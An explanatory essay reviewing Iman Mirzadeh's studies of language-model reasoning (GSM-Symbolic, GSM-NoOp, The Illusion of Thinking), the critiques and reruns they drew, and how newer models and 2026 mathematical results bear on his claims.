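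Earlier evidence is less encouraging. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), telling Llama-2-70B-chat to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its performance on a similar set of problems. Having the model extract the relevant parts of the problem before solving it raised accuracy by about 10 to 12 percent.

Even if a warning works well on newer models, the two sides can read the result differently. Success would show that the model can solve the problem, which counts against the claim that it cannot reason. But it would also show that the model does not reliably use that ability without the warning, which matters in practice because people rarely know in advance which details will mislead it.

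A related objection is that some of the statements are not clearly irrelevant. People usually mention a fact because it matters, and someone who points out that five kiwis are small may not want them counted. But this can't excuse every mistake. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at their stated current prices, and the model has to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent cheaper last year. The right total is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

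*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how much of the drop comes from ambiguity. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the statement added to each problem was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. The models lost about as much accuracy on the unfiltered set as in the original study, but only 0 to 2 points on the filtered set, too little to distinguish from no drop.

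This is the strongest evidence that ambiguity played a large part, but a language model did the filtering, and it may have rejected statements for the same reason that they mislead other models. One rejected statement was that some items had been on sale for €12 the month before, which most people would probably ignore when working out a current price. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, would have kept 36 percent of the problems instead of 12, though the drop was also negligible on the problems it would have kept. With so few problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

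It is also unclear how people would do. The researchers supposed that schoolchildren are much better at spotting irrelevant details, as the Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024) reported, but they did not test any children. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 study by Harp and Mayer in which interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson made people worse at solving problems afterwards. The 2026 paper proposes comparing people and models directly but does not do so.

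If children also subtracted the small kiwis, GSM-NoOp would be a poor test of whether someone can reason at all. But a fall in accuracy from 85 to 22 percent would still be surprising in a child who had mastered the original problems.

### Later models and benchmarks

Later studies confirm that irrelevant details can mislead models, but they cast doubt on the idea that training can't reduce this weakness. Anantheswaran et al. (2025), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, found that irrelevant numbers lowered scores by about 26 percent on average, and that training Qwen-2 and Mistral on such problems improved their performance by about 8 percent. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial problems with precisely controlled distractions. Training on strong distractions also helped, including on kinds of problem the models had not trained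 on.

Stronger models also seem to handle irrelevant context and messy wording better. The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* reported a test of 13 models in which irrelevant context reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 62.5 percent but hardly affected o1-preview. In *GSM-Noise*, a benchmark of school problems with messy wording, closed models were more robust than open ones such as Llama and Qwen.

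In the 2026 rerun, the drop almost vanished for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 once the ambiguous problems were removed. Since this happened even with the 2024 model, the filtering explains the change better than two years of progress does. The drop was still there on the unfiltered problems.

Changing names and numbers already had a negligible effect on GPT-4o and o1-mini in 2024, and there is little reason to expect a larger one in their successors. The effect of irrelevant statements has probably shrunk too, since o1-preview handled them much better than the small open models did. It is hard to say by how much, because Apple keeps the original GSM-NoOp problems private, and nobody outside the company can run newer models on them or check how many were ambiguous.

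## What does he conclude about machine reasoning, and how has that view held up?

*GSM-Symbolic* included only a few reasoning models, such as o1-preview, but Mirzadeh's next study of reasoning concentrated on such models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on moderately hard puzzles but fail completely on harder ones. They released the paper in June 2025, and NeurIPS published a revised version later that year, with an appendix answering critics.

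### Four puzzles

The researchers started with ordinary mathematics tests and again encountered the contamination problem. When allowed the same number of tokens, reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. The larger lead may mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems. But people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggests that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

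Puzzles gave the researchers more control, because they could raise the difficulty one notch at a time without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
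| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into one, moving only top blocks | roughly proportional to *n* |

To move a Hanoi stack of *n* disks, one moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a solver that knows how to apply it to three should also be able to solve ten, given enough time.

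A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

### The collapse

Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without a reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share an underlying network, so the researchers could compare closely matched models with and without reasoning. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. They analyzed 25 answers per model at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

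The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to zero accuracy on the hardest. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks and had close to zero accuracy with eight or more.

The models used more reasoning tokens as problems got harder, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, even though most were well below their token limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and her colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on what longer reasoning can achieve. It could also be a result of training, if writing more on problems the models couldn't solve had rarely led to a reward.

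Claude's written reasoning contained complete attempts at a solution, which the simulator could also check. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the correct solution late, after many failed attempts, and on hard puzzles it never found one.

In a further experiment, the researchers put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that models already know this famous algorithm, so supplying it adds nothing. For the NeurIPS version, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and again found no real improvement. This second test is weaker than it looks, because the Checker Jumping method tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, whereas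 a model following the Hanoi method only has to carry out the steps.

### Did the models run out of room?

The most prominent reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shin (2025) later called the reply satire in a correction to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal club post with the same title as the Apple paper. The reply still needs an answer because some of its arguments are right.

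Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also cut long answers short. In one rerun that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also blamed the experimental setup but praised the study's rigor.

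For the NeurIPS version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped every puzzle with more than 12 disks. They also point out that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and that with eight disks the first illegal move comes at around move 40 of 255. This is a good answer, because a model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list. An illegal move that early needs some other explanation.

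Reruns by other researchers agree. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi. No answer hit the limit, so the paper concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two models working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks. In most trials, they moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or reaching the goal.

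Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. So the models could produce the algorithm. Shojaee and her co-authors don't dispute this, but they think such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the objection to that of a student who wants to use software in an exam on integrating by hand.

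The two sides largely agree that the models could state the procedure but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on how one defines reasoning, and many people who understand the puzzle well would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves.

### Small errors over many moves

Accuracy can also collapse without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, with probability 0.99³¹, or 73 percent. The figure is 28 percent for seven disks, 8 percent for eight, and practically zero for ten. The model's accuracy on each move stays the same, but larger puzzles take far more moves.

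However, this can't be the whole explanation. Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95 percent, a constant error rate would predict about 66 percent at eight disks, but Claude scored close to zero. Its chance of a mistake on each move must have grown with the number of disks. The first error also sometimes came earlier with more disks, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

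Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2 percent of puzzles with sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause but not accumulated errors, since a model can make mistakes without randomness.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides the best evidence that single moves are easy. It describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate run of a model, threw out answers with warning signs, and took votes until one answer led by a set margin. But the system's design broke the task into single moves, so the result is evidence about reliability more than about planning.

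### River Crossing cases with no solution

The critics were right about River Crossing. A boat that holds three people can never get six or more pairs across, yet the June version counted these cases as failures of the models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a boat for *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across when *k* is 2 or 3, and any number when *k* is 4 or more.

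The NeurIPS version leaves out the cases with six or more pairs. In their reply, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and the others explain that a larger boat would change the structure of the puzzle. They don't mention that the dropped cases had no solution, which is a poor way to correct a clear mistake.

They add that their finding still stands because models mostly failed once there were three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. That is true of the models they tested, but in the rerun by Dellibarda Varela's group, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and struggled mainly with four and five pairs in a boat that holds three.

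Gemini also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution is easier than its 197 crossings suggest, because four seats let one pair ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern. Even so, a model that fails at eight disks completed nearly 200 moves of another puzzle, so length alone is not the obstacle.

Lawsen found a smaller problem in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find. The prompt printed in the NeurIPS version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

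### Newer models

Later reasoning models do better on some problems of this kind. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro performed well on block-stacking even when the problems were disguised, which the researchers took as a strong sign of genuine reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested long chains of very simple deductions, such as getting from A to C by way of B. On the largest problems, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of about 1 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested as a non-reasoning model, had an error rate of about 22 percent.

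Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) are much closer to Mirzadeh's position in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The stronger models could handle more complex puzzles but still collapsed eventually, and accuracy often fell by more than 50 percent past the complexity threshold.

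Their interpretation is less convincing than their measurements. They define the threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, so any falling curve has one. They also treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, although their own formula for Tower of Hanoi predicts an abrupt fall from a fixed error rate per move.

The collapse is well established, but stronger models reach it later. That looks more like a limit on reliability than the "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" that Mirzadeh and his co-authors suggested current approaches may be encountering.

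### Intelligence and achievement

Mirzadeh discussed his views more broadly on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. His CV dates the interview to December 2024, and the podcast released it in March 2025. According to the show notes on Metacast (*GSMSymbolic paper*, 2025), he distinguishes intelligence from achievement and thinks language models are limited in how they reason and represent knowledge.

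A third-party summary by VoiceRank gives more of the argument, though not in his own words. Chess grandmasters use computer engines to develop theory, not to memorize moves. The chess program AlphaZero discovered strategies nobody had seen, but it can't apply what it learned outside the game, whereas a person can take an idea like controlling the center and use it elsewhere. Mirzadeh sees a benchmark score as a measure of achievement, and intelligence as closer to how fast a system learns something new. On that view, a program that scores 90 percent after a million examples may well be less intelligent than one that scores 70 percent after ten.

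This is close to the definition in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which the show notes list, and it fits his doctoral work on how networks learn one task after another. But his two reasoning studies hardly test it. Both mostly measure what trained models can achieve when a problem changes or grows, not how quickly they learn. Comparing learning speed would require teaching models and people something new and counting the examples each needs.

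The same summary also credits him with a stronger argument, that the way language models are built prevents them from reasoning beyond the distribution of their training data. The training loss does reward a model for matching the probabilities in its data, but the model could still learn to handle problems unlike those in the data, because a general method may be the best way to predict many different examples. Reasoning models are also trained further with rewards for correct answers, including answers reached by steps that appear in no training text.

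### Novel hypotheses and the mathematics of 2026

Mirzadeh and Farajtabar went further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a talk at NeurIPS on December 2, 2025. They distinguish reasoning from recall, tool use and agent-like behavior in the abstract. They write that true reasoning means solving novel problems, breaking them into steps, generalizing to new contexts, recombining partial results and generating new hypotheses. They call these "capabilities current systems largely lack."

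Less than a year later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

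That July, Terence Tao had discussed another result, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The Jacobian conjecture held that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition can always be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that it is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

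The claim in the abstract is wrong about today's strongest models, at least in mathematics. No model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because none existed. Finding one takes most of the abilities Mirzadeh and Farajtabar list, and proposing a particular map as a counterexample to a famous conjecture is a novel hypothesis in any ordinary sense. They were writing about the systems of December 2025, so the claim may have been fairer then. The date does not excuse the argument that language models by construction cannot get beyond their training data, because that argument covers later models too.

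Pointing to tool use does not support the claim either, because Lean checks a proof but does not come up with one. Human help is a better objection, since Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Mirzadeh's complaint that a right answer reveals little about how a model reached it still applies. Melanie Mitchell, who spoke at the same Apple workshop as Mirzadeh in 2025, discusses the problem in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. One example there is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Testing models on unsolved problems is a good safeguard against that particular mistake, because nobody knows the answers yet.

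The proofs don't change his measurements of older models. They give little evidence about learning speed, because a model may need vastly more training than a mathematician to reach the same result. They also don't show that a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. Lean could reject any faulty step in the 17-million-line Riemann proof, whereas the models in the Hanoi tests had nothing to catch their first illegal move.

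### AI risk

Mirzadeh has no known public position on existential risk, alignment or AI policy. His two reasoning papers are about what models can do, and neither the interview's topic list nor the NeurIPS abstract mentions these subjects.

Other people have drawn conclusions about risk from his work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims about the puzzle study, headlined *Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon*. Mirzadeh and his co-authors describe their puzzles as a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks," and they withheld tools that a model would usually have in practice. A model that makes mistakes when it writes out the moves for an eight-disk puzzle may still be able to write and run a program that solves it, so the puzzle results are a poor guide to how much harm it could do.
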